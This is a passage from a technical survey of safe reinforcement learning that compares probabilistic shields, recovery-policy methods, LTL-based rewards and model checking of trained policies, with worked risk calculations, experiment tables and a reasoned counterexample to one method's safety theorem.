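Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall tested ProbShield with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm that adjusts a neural network in small steps. They computed β by interval iteration.

| Task | States | Threshold ν | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 462 | 0.001 | 25,000 |
| Colour bomb, 9×9 grid | 81 | 0.05 | 25,000 |
| Colour bomb, 15×15 grid | 900 | 0.05 | 100,000 |
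| Bridge crossing, two versions | 400 | 0.01 | 200,000 |
| PAC-MAN, 15×19 maze, one ghost | over 100,000 | 0.01 | 500,000 |

In media streaming, the agent refills a data buffer at a fast or a slow rate. It loses a point whenever the buffer is empty and breaks the rule if it uses the fast rate more than 20 times in 40 steps. In the grid tasks, the agent earns one point for reaching a goal without touching a bomb or falling into lava. Each move goes in the wrong direction with probability 0.1 in the colour bomb task and 0.04 in the bridge task. The PAC-MAN agent collects coins, which the safety model does not include.

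The shielded agent stayed within the threshold throughout training in every task. Its reward reached 1, or nearly 1, in all the grid tasks. It usually learned slightly more slowly than the unshielded agent, but much more slowly in the bridge tasks, where the unshielded agent immediately took the dangerous direct route. The shielded agent converged within 100,000 steps in every task.

The comparison also included two algorithms that limit expected cost: constrained policy optimisation (CPO) and PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a weighted cost to the objective. Both learned to respect the limit but earned much less reward. The strict limits seemed to be the cause, so the group repeated the test with a limit of 0.5 and three runs per setting instead of ten. CPO then came close to the optimum in media streaming and the small colour-bomb task, though much more slowly than the shielded agent. PPO-Lagrangian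 failed in both, and neither algorithm converged within a million steps in the larger grid tasks.

These results confirm that the method works on small and medium-sized models, but the comparison is uneven because the shield, unlike the other two algorithms, used the exact transition probabilities that matter for safety. The experiments also did not compare the method with another shield, such as the δ rule, so they do not measure how much the budget itself contributes.

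*ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) extends the budget to limits on expected cost and to agents without a model. A learned estimate of future cost replaces β, and the guaranteed bound on cost depends on the estimate's accuracy. The paper proves that the shield preserves the optimum when the environment is deterministic.

### Rules about risk itself

A threshold on the whole run allows dangerous stretches as long as they are rare. In the two-room example with ν = 0.1, the agent may enter room A with a remaining risk of 0.2. A designer might want to forbid this, for instance because a human should take over in any state that risky. No LTL formula with a single threshold can express this rule, because the rule limits the probability of a future breach at each state along the run.

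Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, in *SC2*, extend the budget to a logic that can express it, Continuing Probabilistic Computation Tree Logic (CPCTL). Its formulas describe states. They combine basic facts and their negations with "and", and they include statements P≥p(ψ), which hold in a state if the policy satisfies ψ from there with probability at least p. Here ψ has the form "Φ₁ holds until Φ₂ does, including at that moment, or for ever", and Φ₁ and Φ₂ may contain further probability statements. The logic allows no "or" between state formulas. The rule that the agent should rarely enter a state with poor prospects becomes

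P≥0.9( G P≥0.9( G ¬unsafe ) ).

With probability at least 0.9, the run never reaches a state from which the chance of staying safe is below 0.9. CPCTL can also set several limits at once, such as one for collisions and a stricter one for fires.

The budget rule now gives the agent one counter for each "until" formula ψ = Φ₁ U Φ₂. Each counter is a lower bound on the probability of satisfying its formula, whereas y is an upper bound on the risk, so the inequality is reversed and a counter may be at most the average of the next counters. Each state also carries a truth value for every state formula. P≥p(ψ) counts as true only if the counter of ψ is at least p. A counter must be 0 wherever Φ₁ is not true, and it may be 1 where Φ₁ and Φ₂ are both true.

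In the two-room example, let c₁ be the counter for staying safe and c₂ the counter for always having good prospects. If the agent saves its whole budget for room A, c₁ is 0.8 there and 1 in room B. The average of 0.9 would satisfy a plain threshold. But 0.8 is below 0.9, so c₂ must be 0 in room A. The average of c₂ is then at most ½, and the shield rejects the choice. If the agent divides the budget evenly, c₁ is 0.9 in both rooms. It can then take the lucrative action half the time and keep c₂ at 0.9 in room A and 1 in room B, and the average of 0.95 is high enough.

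Third, the minimum risk no longer determines which counters the agent can keep to. Raising one counter may require lowering another, so each state needs a whole set of achievable combinations of counters. The program computes these sets by value iteration on sets instead of numbers. For the agent never to get stuck, every combination in a state's set must follow from combinations in the sets of the next states. The paper's definition reverses this inclusion, so even the set of all combinations would satisfy it, but the paper's results need the version given here.

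The two main theorems still hold with these changes. Every policy that obeys the shield satisfies the formula, including during training, and the best such policy earns as much reward as the best safe policy. To use PPO, the program moves the network's proposed probabilities and counters towards a known allowed choice until they meet the conditions.

The experiments used media streaming, the 15×15 colour-bomb grid and two PAC-MAN mazes, the larger with over 100,000 states in its safety model. They used the formula above, with an inner probability of 0.6 and an outer probability of 0.5 or 0.9. The paper reports learning curves for the reward, averaged over five runs for PAC-MAN and three for the other environments. It supports its safety claim with a proof and does not report a violation rate. It also does not compare SC2 with other methods, because its authors know of none that handle such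 formulas.

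## Handing over to a backup policy

ProbShield requires the agent to set a budget for every possible next state, which complicates the learning algorithm's choice. A simpler kind of shield has a backup policy, which engineers build or train only for safety. The agent may act freely as long as the backup policy could still take over afterwards at little risk.

### From Simplex to Recovery RL

The idea comes from control engineering. In 2001 Lui Sha described the Simplex architecture, which switches between a high-performance control subsystem and a high-assurance one. The combined system gains the features of the high-performance subsystem while keeping the safety of the high-assurance one (Crenshaw, 2008). Bak (2009), in *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture for Real-Time Embedded System Safety*, applied Simplex to machines whose main controller was too complex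 to verify, so that only the simpler safety controller needed a proof. Model predictive shielding applies the same scheme to reinforcement learning, but Goodall (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, points out that it assumes a known and deterministic environment.

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) dropped that assumption and learned both policies from data. The task policy maximises reward, and the recovery policy tries to avoid violations. A learned function, the safety critic, estimates the discounted probability of a violation if the agent takes a proposed action and then continues with its current mixture of the two policies. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead.

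The critic and the recovery policy first train on recorded data that contains violations, so the agent does not have to cause every violation they learn from. When the recovery policy overrides an action, the learning algorithm attributes the outcome to the action the task policy proposed. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed its task.

In six simulated tasks with ten runs each, the method's ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. On a surgical robot steering around obstacles using camera images, the ratio was three times that of the next best method. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred, which suggests that the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy could not avert it. Thananjeyan and colleagues left formal guarantees to future work.

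### The two policies of RECREG

RECREG, the method of Goodall and Belardinelli, applies this scheme to the product MDP and adds guarantees. Its backup policy learns from a cost of 1 for each step in a violating state. The discount factor γ applies only in violating states, so every run that breaks the rule costs

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ),

no matter when the breach occurs. A policy that minimises the expected cost therefore also minimises the probability of a breach.

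At step t the task policy proposes an action a in the product state x. Let Q_safe(x, a) be the probability of a breach if the agent takes a and the backup policy makes every later choice. The shield admits the action if

Q_safe(x, a) < ε_t,

where ε_t is the limit for that step. Otherwise the backup policy chooses the action. If the backup policy is the safest possible, Q_safe equals Q_min, and the shield admits a exactly in the states of S\*(a, ε_t). A weaker backup policy makes the shield stricter. In Goodall's version for continuous systems, a simple linear controller served as the backup for a simulated hopping robot. The shield intervened at every step, and the robot earned the full reward for staying upright but none for moving forward.

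Recovery RL measures the risk of taking an action and then continuing with the mixture. Suppose the limit is 0.15 and the task policy of the two-trip robot always prefers the short way. For "short" in corridor1, Recovery RL's critic would give 0.19, because the mixture would go short again in corridor2. RECREG's test gives 0.118 and admits the action. Goodall and Belardinelli regard Recovery RL's test as too conservative, but with a limit of 0.15 at every step, RECREG would admit "short" both times, and the true risk of the run would be 0.19. Like any fixed limit on single actions, RECREG's test can let the total risk exceed the threshold for the whole run, so the step limits have to add up to at most that threshold.

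### Dividing the threshold among the steps

The paper writes ε for the threshold ν. For runs of T steps, the designer can set each step's limit to ε/T. For endless runs, the limits have to shrink, for instance as ε_t = 6ε/(π²(t + 1)²). The limit is then 0.61ε at the first step, 0.15ε at the second and 0.006ε at the tenth, so the task policy soon has to avoid almost all risk.

In the two-trip world, only the two crossings from a corridor involve a choice, so at a threshold of 0.12 the designer might give each crossing a limit of 0.06 and every other step a limit of 0. "Short" has a risk of 0.118 in corridor1 and 0.1 in corridor2, so the shield admits only "long". The total risk is then 0.0396, a third of the threshold. Limits of 0.119 and 0.001 would let the robot go short on the first trip and long on the second, with a risk of 0.118, but the designer would have to decide in advance which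 trip matters more.

### A gap in the main theorem

The main safety theorem states that if the backup policy's risk is below ε in every initial state and the step limits sum to at most ε, then the shielded agent's risk is at most ε, whatever the task policy does.

The conditions are too weak for this conclusion. Let ε be 0.1, and suppose that every action at the first step breaks the rule with probability 0.09. An agent that survives reaches a state with a harmless action and an attractive one that breaks the rule with probability 0.09. The designer sets the two limits to 0.005 and 0.095. Both conditions hold, because the limits sum to 0.1 and the backup policy's risk from the start is 0.09. At the first step the shield refuses the proposed action, and the backup policy takes one that is just as dangerous. At the second step the shield admits the attractive action, because 0.09 is below 0.095.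 The total risk is

0.09 + 0.91 × 0.09 ≈ 0.172.

For a small ε, the same construction with two risks of 0.9ε gives a total close to 1.8ε. The theorem can also fail in the two-trip world. At a threshold of 0.101, with limits of 0 in corridor1 and 0.1005 in corridor2, the backup policy takes the long route on the first trip and the task policy takes the short route on the second. The resulting risk is 0.118, which is above the threshold.

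The proof in the appendix considers the last step t at which the task policy acted, and correctly places the risk from then on below ε_t. For the earlier steps, it adds up the limits ε₀ to ε_{t−1}, but these limits apply only to actions that the shield admitted. When the shield refuses an action, the backup policy's action may be riskier than the limit, and the proof does not count that risk. Neither the theorem nor the appendix has a condition that excludes this case.

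A weaker bound does hold. Let V_safe(x) be the backup policy's risk from x, and follow its expected value along the run. It stays the same whenever the backup policy acts. When the task policy acts, the expected value after the step is Q_safe(x, a), which is below ε_t, so it rises by less than ε_t. V_safe is 1 once the rule is broken, so the total risk is at most

V_safe(x₀) + ε₀ + ε₁ + ε₂ + …,

which is less than 2ε under the theorem's conditions.

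The argument also shows that the theorem can be repaired by requiring the backup policy's initial risk to be at most ε₀, not just below ε. The expected value after the first step is then at most ε₀ whichever policy acts, and the total is at most ε. The theorem in Goodall avoids the problem with the stricter condition that every run starts where the backup controller is certain to stay safe. In the two-trip world, the repair rules out "short" in both corridors however the limits are divided, because the unavoidable risk of 0.0396 leaves only 0.0804 of the threshold for the later steps.

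### Updating what remains of the threshold

Goodall and Belardinelli call equal limits overly conservative and describe an alternative that starts with the whole threshold and reduces it during the run. Subtracting Q_safe from the remaining threshold at each step would count future risk twice. After going long in corridor1, the robot would have 0.12 − 0.0396 = 0.0804 left, too little for "short" in corridor2, even though the total risk of going long then short is 0.118, below the 0.12 threshold.

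They therefore subtract only the risk r of an immediate breach and adjust for the fact that the agent has survived the step. The paper describes this in words. As a formula, a remaining budget y becomes

y′ = (y − r)/(1 − r).

In the two-trip world, this gives the same budgets as ProbShield, 0.102 after the long way and 0.0222 after the short way, so the shield again allows both mixed orders.

The main theorem does not cover this update, because the limits no longer sum to ε. The update can fail when a breach becomes inevitable before it happens. Suppose a robot that drifts off course enters a passage whose only exit is the office. No action in the corridors then has any immediate risk, so the budget stays at 0.12 and the shield allows "short" on both trips, for a total risk of 0.19. ProbShield excludes this case, because its second condition requires the agent to reserve a budget of 1 for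 the passage.

### Learning with refused actions

Early in training the shield may wrongly admit a dangerous action with a high reward. The task policy may then keep proposing that action after the shield has learned to refuse it. Recovery RL's relabelling does not prevent this, according to Goodall and Belardinelli, who instead set the value of every refused action to zero. The task policy's estimate Q(x, a) moves towards

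- E[ R + γ · max Q(x′, a′) ] if x belongs to S\*(a, ε_t), where the maximum runs over the next actions a′;
- 0 otherwise.

They prove that repeating this update leads to a single solution, the best values an agent can achieve with the admitted actions. The proof requires non-negative rewards, so that a refused action is never valued above an admitted one. Media streaming, one of their test tasks, violates this condition because each fast refill subtracts a point. Zero is then the highest possible value, so the task policy may prefer refused actions and leave control to the backup policy. Adding 1 to every reward would avoid the problem, since all runs of this task have the same length.

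The update also ignores any reward the agent earns after a handover if the backup policy's action exceeds the step limit too. The proof treats the set of admitted actions in a product state as fixed, which is true for equal limits but not for a budget that depends on the agent's earlier actions.

### Three ways to check an action

The shield uses Q_safe, a risk over the whole future. Two of RECREG's three modes calculate it over a finite horizon. They assume that if any action's long-run risk reaches the limit, its risk within a fixed number of steps, H\*, does too. Goodall and Belardinelli give the example of a submarine that fails to surface and runs out of oxygen within a known time.

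In a finite model with a fixed limit, such a number exists unless some long-run risk exactly equals the limit and the risk within any finite number of steps stays below it. It is hard to know how large the number must be. For "short" in corridor1 and a limit of 0.11, four steps suffice, but three are too few because the risk within three steps is 0.1, while the long-run risk is 0.118. In the slow state from the discussion of value iteration, where each step carries a risk of 0.0005, a limit of 0.06 requires 128 steps. The paper suggests increasing H\* until the agent reaches the desired level of safety.

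In exact mode, the designer knows the transition probabilities, and a program computes the safest policy and its risks before training. The safety guarantee then applies from the first episode, provided the main theorem is repaired.

**Model-based mode.** The agent estimates each transition probability by the observed frequency P̂(s, a, s′) and calculates the risk over H\* steps with these estimates. For a margin ε′ below ε_t, suppose that the estimated distribution after every state and action differs from the true one by at most ε′/H\* in total variation, the largest difference in the probability of any event. The errors add up over H\* steps to at most ε′. The shield admits an action only if its estimated risk is at most ε_t − ε′, so the true risk stays within ε_t. To reach this accuracy with probability 1 − δ, the agent has to try each action in each state at least on the order of

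(H\*/ε′)² · |S| · log(|A||S|/δ)

times, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of world states and actions. The count does not involve the automaton, whose moves the agent already knows. The probability that the guarantee fails is at most the sum over all steps of 2δ, so for an endless run with a constant δ the guarantee is empty.

The bound is very large even for small problems. With the constants in the proof, the two-trip building with H\* = 4, ε′ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 needs about 3.4 million tries of each action in each room. For the media-streaming experiment, with 20 states, H\* = 5 and ε′ = 0.0005, the figure is over five billion. The tested version ran at about 90 steps per second there, or fewer than eight million a day, so the theorem does not cover its results. The bound also requires the agent to try dangerous actions, which the shield is supposed to block, as often as harmless ones.

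In model-free mode, the agent learns the risks directly, without estimating transition probabilities. It keeps a separate estimate for each number of steps left and updates it after each observed move. The target is 1 if the move broke the rule. Otherwise, it is the estimate for the next state and the backup policy's action there, with one step fewer left. If the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, these estimates converge with probability 1 to the true risks over H\* steps, but their accuracy is not guaranteed after any finite amount of training.

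### Results on small models

Goodall and Belardinelli tested the two learning modes on nine tasks and report averages over ten training runs and the last 100 episodes of each. In the colour-bomb tasks, rule 1 forbids stepping on a bomb. Rule 2 requires an agent that has stepped on one to stay there for one more step. Rule 3 gives it ten steps to reach a marked cell and remain there.

| Task | Required safety | Model-free | Model-based |
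|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | 0.961 | 0.985 |
| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Bridge crossing, second version | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.985 |
| Colour bomb 9×9, rule 1 | 0.95 | 0.996 | 0.980 |
| Colour bomb 9×9, rule 2 | 0.95 | 0.996 | 0.993 |
| Colour bomb 15×15, rule 1 | 0.99 | 0.980 | 0.986 |
| Colour bomb 15×15, rule 2 | 0.99 | 0.978 | 0.967 |
| Colour bomb 15×15, rule 3 | 0.99 | 0.979 | 0.996 |
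| Mini PAC-MAN | 0.99 | 0.894 | 0.984 |

The model-free and model-based versions each miss the required level in four of the nine tasks. The model-free version falls short by 0.010 to 0.012 in three tasks on the larger colour-bomb grid and by 0.096 in Mini PAC-MAN, where it broke the rule in more than one episode in ten instead of one in a hundred. The model-based version falls short by 0.005 in the second bridge task, by 0.004 and 0.023 in two tasks on the larger colour-bomb grid, and by 0.006 in Mini PAC-MAN. In Mini PAC-MAN it was fairly safe but almost never collected the food, earning only 0.063 of a possible reward of 1. The appendix gives a requirement of 0.975 for the larger colour-bomb grid instead of 0.99. Under that requirement, the only colour-bomb result that fails is the model-based version's 0.967.

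The competing methods had trouble too, and none reached the required 0.99 in Mini PAC-MAN. In media streaming, the model-free version earned the highest return of all the methods that met the requirement. In bridge crossing, three methods that limit expected cost earned nothing, while RECREG earned 0.998. But on the 9×9 colour-bomb grid, some of these methods met the requirement and earned the full reward of 1, while RECREG earned between 0.71 and 0.94.

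The exact mode was compared with ProbShield, which also needs the transition probabilities:

| Task | Required safety | RECREG: return, safety | ProbShield: return, safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | −21.4, 0.951 | −26.0, 0.990 |
| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.000, 1.000 | 0.933, 0.978 |
| Colour bomb 15×15, rule 3 | 0.99 | 26.3, 0.997 | 19.0, 0.985 |
| Mini PAC-MAN | 0.99 | 0.995, 0.997 | 0.966, 0.993 |

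RECREG had higher returns than ProbShield in every task. It missed the requirement by 0.009 in media streaming, and ProbShield missed it by 0.005 in the colour-bomb grid. Both misses are within one standard error, so chance could explain them. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute ProbShield's lower returns to its large set of choices, which grows with the number of actions and next states.

The media-streaming comparison probably used different safety thresholds for the two methods. ProbShield's listed settings give 0.01, while RECREG had 0.04. ProbShield's safety of 0.990 matches the stricter threshold, so that threshold may explain part of its lower return.

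### Seaquest

For larger problems, Goodall and Belardinelli combine RECREG with DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment from images and trains on runs simulated with that model. Before each action, the program simulates 512 continuations that start with the task policy's action and then follow the backup policy, and counts how many break the rule.

The Seaquest experiments used two rules. The first requires the submarine to surface only with a diver, to keep enough oxygen and to avoid being hit, and its automaton has 5 states. The second sets a 30-step deadline for surfacing with a diver. The appendix gives its automaton 32 states instead of 31, which matches the earlier count of k + 2. The table shows averages over five training runs.

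| Method | Rule 1: return | Rule 1: violations per 10,000 | Rule 2: return | Rule 2: violations per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 without safety rule | 2,440 | 5.30 | 2,440 | 17.9 |
| DreamerV3 with a penalty for violations | 706 | 9.83 | 580 | 1.86 |
| Approximate model-based shielding | 2,350 | 4.20 | 2,480 | 2.00 |
| RECREG | 3,140 | 4.43 | 2,700 | 2.52 |

RECREG had the highest return under both rules, but the older shield, which also checks actions in a learned model, had slightly fewer violations. Under the second rule, the difference in return between the two shields was smaller than either one's standard error. Under the first rule, the unrestricted agent also rarely committed violations, because the rule mostly describes good play.

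These experiments used a fixed limit of 0.01 at every step, and a game can last 27,000 steps. The limits add up to 1 after 100 steps, so the theorem gives no useful bound on the risk over a whole game, even with the repair.

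## Training freely and verifying the finished policy

ProbShield and RECREG both restrict the agent while it learns. The alternative is to let it learn without restriction, even when it breaks the rule, and then compute the risk of the resulting policy. This suits training in a simulator, where a breach harms nobody. The rule can still guide training, because an automaton can also supply rewards.

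### Rewards from the automaton

In *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance*, Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2019) derive the reward from an LTL formula instead of having a designer write it by hand. They use a Büchi automaton, which accepts infinite traces that visit its accepting states infinitely often. A formula may need several sets of accepting states, and a run must then keep returning to all of them. The agent tracks the automaton's state and earns a reward whenever the automaton enters a set it has not yet visited in the current round. A new round begins once it has visited every set. The agent learns by Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the value of each action in each state and needs no transition probabilities.

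For a safety rule, the accepting states of this automaton are those in which the rule is still unbroken, whereas the property automaton accepts bad prefixes. Under the sample rule, the robot earns a reward at every step it spends in *clean* or *carrying*, and no reward after it breaks the rule.

For finite models, Hasanbeig and colleagues prove that the learned policy converges to one with the highest possible probability of satisfying the formula. The proof requires that the agent try every action in every product state infinitely often and that the discount factor γ be "properly tuned". For continuous states, they replace the table of values with a neural network and offer experiments instead of a proof.

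If the discount factor γ is too low, the agent can prefer a certain but delayed breach of a safety rule to a small immediate risk of one. Suppose one action breaks the rule at once with probability 0.05 and is otherwise harmless, while another leads to a certain breach 100 steps later. If each safe step earns 1 − γ, a run that never breaks the rule earns 1 in total, and a run that breaks it after n steps earns 1 − γⁿ. At γ = 0.9, the certain breach has an expected return of 0.99997 and the safer action 0.95, so the agent learns to choose the certain breach. At γ = 0.9999, the certain breach has a return of about 0.01, while the safer action still has 0.95. The proof treats the discounted reward as proportional to the probability of satisfying the formula, which is approximately true here only when γ is close to 1.

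Bozkurt and colleagues give each safe step a reward of r and set the discount factor to 1 − r. They prove that, for small enough r, the actions with the highest value are exactly those with the lowest risk. Their theorem does not give a threshold for r in a given model, but they used 0.0001 in their experiment.

### Ranking safety above the task

Bozkurt and colleagues give the agent three goals in strict order: a safety rule, a task written in LTL, and ordinary reward. The agent keeps a separate table of values for each. In every state it first selects the actions whose safety value is within a small tolerance of the best. Among these it keeps the best for the task, and from those it usually takes the one with the highest reward.

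The example is a grid of 30 cells in which the robot slips sideways with probability 0.2. The robot must never spend two consecutive steps in a certain cell, and its task is to reach the right-hand side and remain there. One route passes through that cell. It always completes the task but obeys the safety rule with probability only 0.8. The other route always obeys the safety rule but completes the task with probability only 0.64, because the robot can get stuck. An agent that maximises the probability of satisfying both formulas together takes the first route, because 0.8 exceeds 0.64, while the ranked agent takes the safe route.

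Apart from the tolerance, the first selection keeps only the actions with Q_min = V_min, the same ones the relative shield allows at δ = 1, so the ranked agent has the same weakness as that shield. The two-trip robot learns to stand still if it can wait in the corridors. Otherwise it always takes the long way, however much reward the short way would bring and whatever threshold the designer would accept.

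A penalty for breaches lets the designer trade risk against reward, but its size does not show what the resulting risk will be. Suppose the two-trip robot gets an extra reward of 1 each time it goes short and a penalty of c for a breach. Without discounting, the best policy is to go short twice if c is below 12.5, with a risk of 0.19, and to go long twice if c is above about 12.76. The robot goes short once, with a risk of 0.118, only in the narrow range between these values. Guo and colleagues also consider simple rewards and penalties ineffective when the task conflicts with safety. They train with a constraint on the worst violation along the run, but their algorithm solves a version that averages this constraint over sampled states, so it does not determine the trained policy's risk either.

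None of these methods limits the number of breaches during training. Convergence requires the agent to keep trying dangerous actions. Bozkurt and colleagues' agent acts at random with probability 0.5 at the start and 0.005 at the end, and its random choices include actions it has already found unsafe. Training on the small grid took about 134 million steps. Since the theorems apply only in the limit of endless training, the final policy from any actual run still needs to be checked.

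### From a policy to a Markov chain

Once the policy is fixed, no choices remain, and the product becomes a Markov chain. For a policy that takes action a in product state x with probability π(a | x), the chain moves from x to x′ with probability

P_π(x, x′) = Σ π(a | x) · P⊗(x, a, x′),

where the sum runs over the actions. The risk V_π is 1 at violating states and 0 at states from which the chain cannot reach a violating one. Everywhere else

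V_π(x) = Σ P_π(x, x′) · V_π(x′).

This is a system of linear equations with exactly one solution, and it is easier to solve than the equations for V_min.

Suppose the two-trip robot picks "short" half the time at each crossing. The risk of one crossing is then ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0.02 = 0.06. The equations give V_π = 0.06 in corridor2, and the same in lab2 and wash1. In corridor1 they give

0.06 + 0.94 × 0.06 = 1 − 0.94² = 0.1164,

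and the policy passes at ν = 0.12. A robot that always picks "short" with the same probability could raise that probability to about 0.524 before failing. The relative shield at δ = 0.3, by contrast, would interfere in corridor2 by blocking "short" there, although the policy already meets the threshold.

### Querying the network at every state

A neural network has no table of action probabilities, but it can be queried for an action in each state. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that does this. Starting from the initial state, the tool gets an action from the network and adds every state that action can lead to. It repeats this for each new state until none is left, then passes the finished chain to the model checker Storm. The tool uses only the network's outputs, so the network's size and internal structure do not matter.

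| Task | States and transitions of the full MDP | States and transitions of the chain | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 8,576 and 39,608 | 252 and 507 | 5 s |
| Collision avoidance, 10×10 grid | 1.08 million and 119 million | 1.00 million and 29 million | 3,332 s |
| Collision avoidance, 11×11 grid | 1.89 million and 212 million | 1.77 million and 52 million | 4,223 s |
| Collision avoidance, 12×12 grid | 3.15 million and 360 million | 2.99 million and 89 million | 6,619 s to build, then the check failed |

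On a laptop with 8 GB of memory, Storm ran out of memory on the full 10×10 model but could check the chain. Building the chain took over 90% of the time. The method saves more when the policy visits fewer states. The taxi reached 3% of the states, while the agent with moving obstacles reached almost all of them.

This version of the tool followed only the most probable action, which can badly misjudge a policy that chooses actions at random. A robot that goes short 49% of the time would be treated as always going long, and its risk would come out as 0.0396 instead of 0.115. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, include every action with positive probability and weight each one as in the formula for P_π. On a simplified version of the game Crazy Climber, the old method gave a collision probability of 0 when the correct value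 was 1.

The correction adds a lot of computation. For an agent avoiding two obstacles, the chain grew from 625 states to 15,625 and the time from 1.5 to 1,325 seconds, while the result stayed at 0.84. In every task tested, the chain had as many states as the full MDP, so the method lost its main advantage when the policy was randomising. Building and checking the full MDP took only 2 seconds in the obstacle task, because it needs no network queries, but it gives only the highest risk under any policy, which was 1.

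In *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) trained a network with PPO to maintain three bridges over 20 years on a shared budget. The reward covered only the bridges' survival and the cost of repairs. The full model has 156,579 states and 50.9 million transitions, while the chain induced by the trained policy has 27,856 states and 227,468 transitions. The calculation took 51 seconds. Under the trained policy, the probability that a bridge fails was 0.0355, although another policy can reduce it to 0. The trained policy would pass at a threshold of 0.05 and fail at 0.01.

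Gross then gave the network a false date, so that every year looked like one of the last four. The failure probability rose to 0.075. This is consistent with a policy that cuts back on maintenance towards the end, when later failures no longer affect the reward. The transition probabilities are artificial, so the figures are not evidence about real bridges.

The other application is sepsis treatment, in a model with 717 states built from about 17,000 patient records. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) reports a learned policy with a survival probability of 0.8751, the highest any policy can achieve in the model. This result is weak evidence for free training, because the network first imitated an optimal policy computed from the full model, and a shield then replaced every suboptimal action during further training. The study also found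 that the network relied mostly on the previous fluid dose and much less on the patient's condition. A policy can be optimal in the model for reasons that may not carry over to patients.

### Bounding the network over regions

Querying each state is impossible when the state includes a continuous quantity, such as the robot's exact position in the corridor. Edoardo Bacci and David Parker's alternative, summarised by Gross and Spieker, divides the states into regions and computes bounds on the network's output that hold throughout each region. Their 2020 method covers a limited number of steps and looks for regions of starting positions from which the policy is safe enough. A 2022 version handles policies that choose actions at random. It produces an interval MDP, in which each transition probability is known only to lie between two numbers. A model checker takes the worst case within these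 intervals, which gives an upper bound on the risk.

Suppose the bounds show that the network picks "short" with a probability between 0.45 and 0.52 wherever the robot stands in either corridor. The risk of a crossing is then at most 0.02 + 0.08 × 0.52 = 0.0616, and the risk of the run is at most 1 − 0.9384² ≈ 0.119, so the policy passes at ν = 0.12. If the bounds were 0.4 and 0.6, the worst case would be about 0.131, and the check would fail even for a network that picks "short" with probability 0.5 everywhere. The program would then have to refine its regions and compute tighter bounds.

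The 2022 method finds the bounds by solving linear programs in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. A common type of network unit outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, and a 0-or-1 unknown records which case applies. Large networks need many such unknowns. Gross and Spieker state that these methods do not scale well to networks with many layers and neurons, and Gross and colleagues add that they restrict the kinds of network allowed. Both criticisms come from developers of the competing approach, which accepts any network but requires discrete states and actions.

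### Counting episodes without a breach

If neither approach is feasible, engineers can simulate the policy and count breaches. If the true risk is at least 0.01, the probability that n independent episodes all end without a breach is at most 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 0.05 at n = 299. So about 300 episodes without a breach show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 0.01. If one breach occurs, reaching the same conclusion takes 473 episodes. Showing that the risk is below 0.001 takes about 3,000 episodes without a breach.

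These numbers do not depend on the size of the model. The test also works for policies with memory and for networks that see only images. But close cases require far more data. For the robot with a risk of 0.1164, the test needs roughly 21,000 episodes before the expected margin of error is small enough to separate its risk from the threshold of 0.12, while the same comparison can be made by solving linear equations with eight unknowns.

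Even many episodes without a violation don't prove that a policy is safe. A policy with a risk of exactly 0.01 passes the 299-episode test about one time in twenty. If a team trains and tests 20 such policies, at least one passes with probability 0.64, so a team that retrains until a policy passes needs a stricter test. Episodes also have to end, so they can miss most of a long-run risk, as in the slow state from the discussion of value iteration. Hasanbeig and colleagues note that statistical methods work well for rules over a limited number of steps but cover only a few kinds of rule without a time limit.

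Medical researchers often cannot run the policy, so they estimate its value from records of past treatment. Gross points out that such estimates vary with the data and carry no formal guarantee, whereas a model checker computes the exact probability. That probability is exact only for the model, which in the sepsis study also comes from past records, dated 2001 to 2012.

### When the check fails

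A policy that passes an exact check needs no shield while it runs, and no filter has kept it from using harmless actions. The check does not repair a policy that fails. If the robot picks "short" with probability 0.6 at each crossing, its risk is 1 − 0.932² ≈ 0.131. The equations also give the risk at every product state, so engineers can see where it arises, but they do not show which change to the network would lower it with the smallest loss of reward.

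When the model is known, a crude repair is to have the robot follow the learned policy with probability 0.876 and the safest policy otherwise, choosing at the start of each run. This brings the total risk to 0.12. But the safest policy comes from the full product, which using the chain was meant to avoid building. Hasanbeig and colleagues also cite an automated method that passes the chain to a model checker and repairs the learned policy.

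Any change to the network can change the chain, so engineers have to repeat the check after each round of training. The check takes a minute for the bridges and more than an hour for the 11×11 collision grid. If an agent keeps learning after deployment, its next update could invalidate the check, but ProbShield does not have this problem.

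## Can a shield be both safe and unrestrictive?

When ν = 0, the absolute shield meets the limit and never alters a safe policy. When ν is above zero, the δ rule can allow too much risk and the cautious rule can block too much, while ProbShield requires the agent to supply budgets along with its actions. Heck and colleagues proved that, for ν above zero, no shield without such budgets can both meet the limit and leave every safe policy unaltered.

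### Two demands

In this framework, a shield is a function that takes the history and the agent's current choice and returns the choice that the agent carries out. The history lists the states, the actions and the probability distribution from which the agent drew each action. The current choice is also a distribution over actions. Because the shield can use the whole history, it can track the automaton state and any running count. But the designer fixes the function in advance, and it does not depend on the agent's policy.

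A shield turns every policy π into a new policy T(π), which proposes what π proposes and carries out what the shield returns. The history records the choices carried out, not the ones refused. The shield *allows* π if T(π) = π, which means that it never changes anything π does. A designer would like two things:

- strong safety: for every policy π, the risk of T(π) is at most ν;
- strong permissiveness: the shield allows every policy whose risk is at most ν.

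### The five-state example

Suppose the agent starts in a state with only one action, which leads to a left or right room with probability ½ each. In each room, the agent can take a harmless action, which ends the run safely, or a fatal one, which certainly breaks the rule. The threshold is ν = 0.5.

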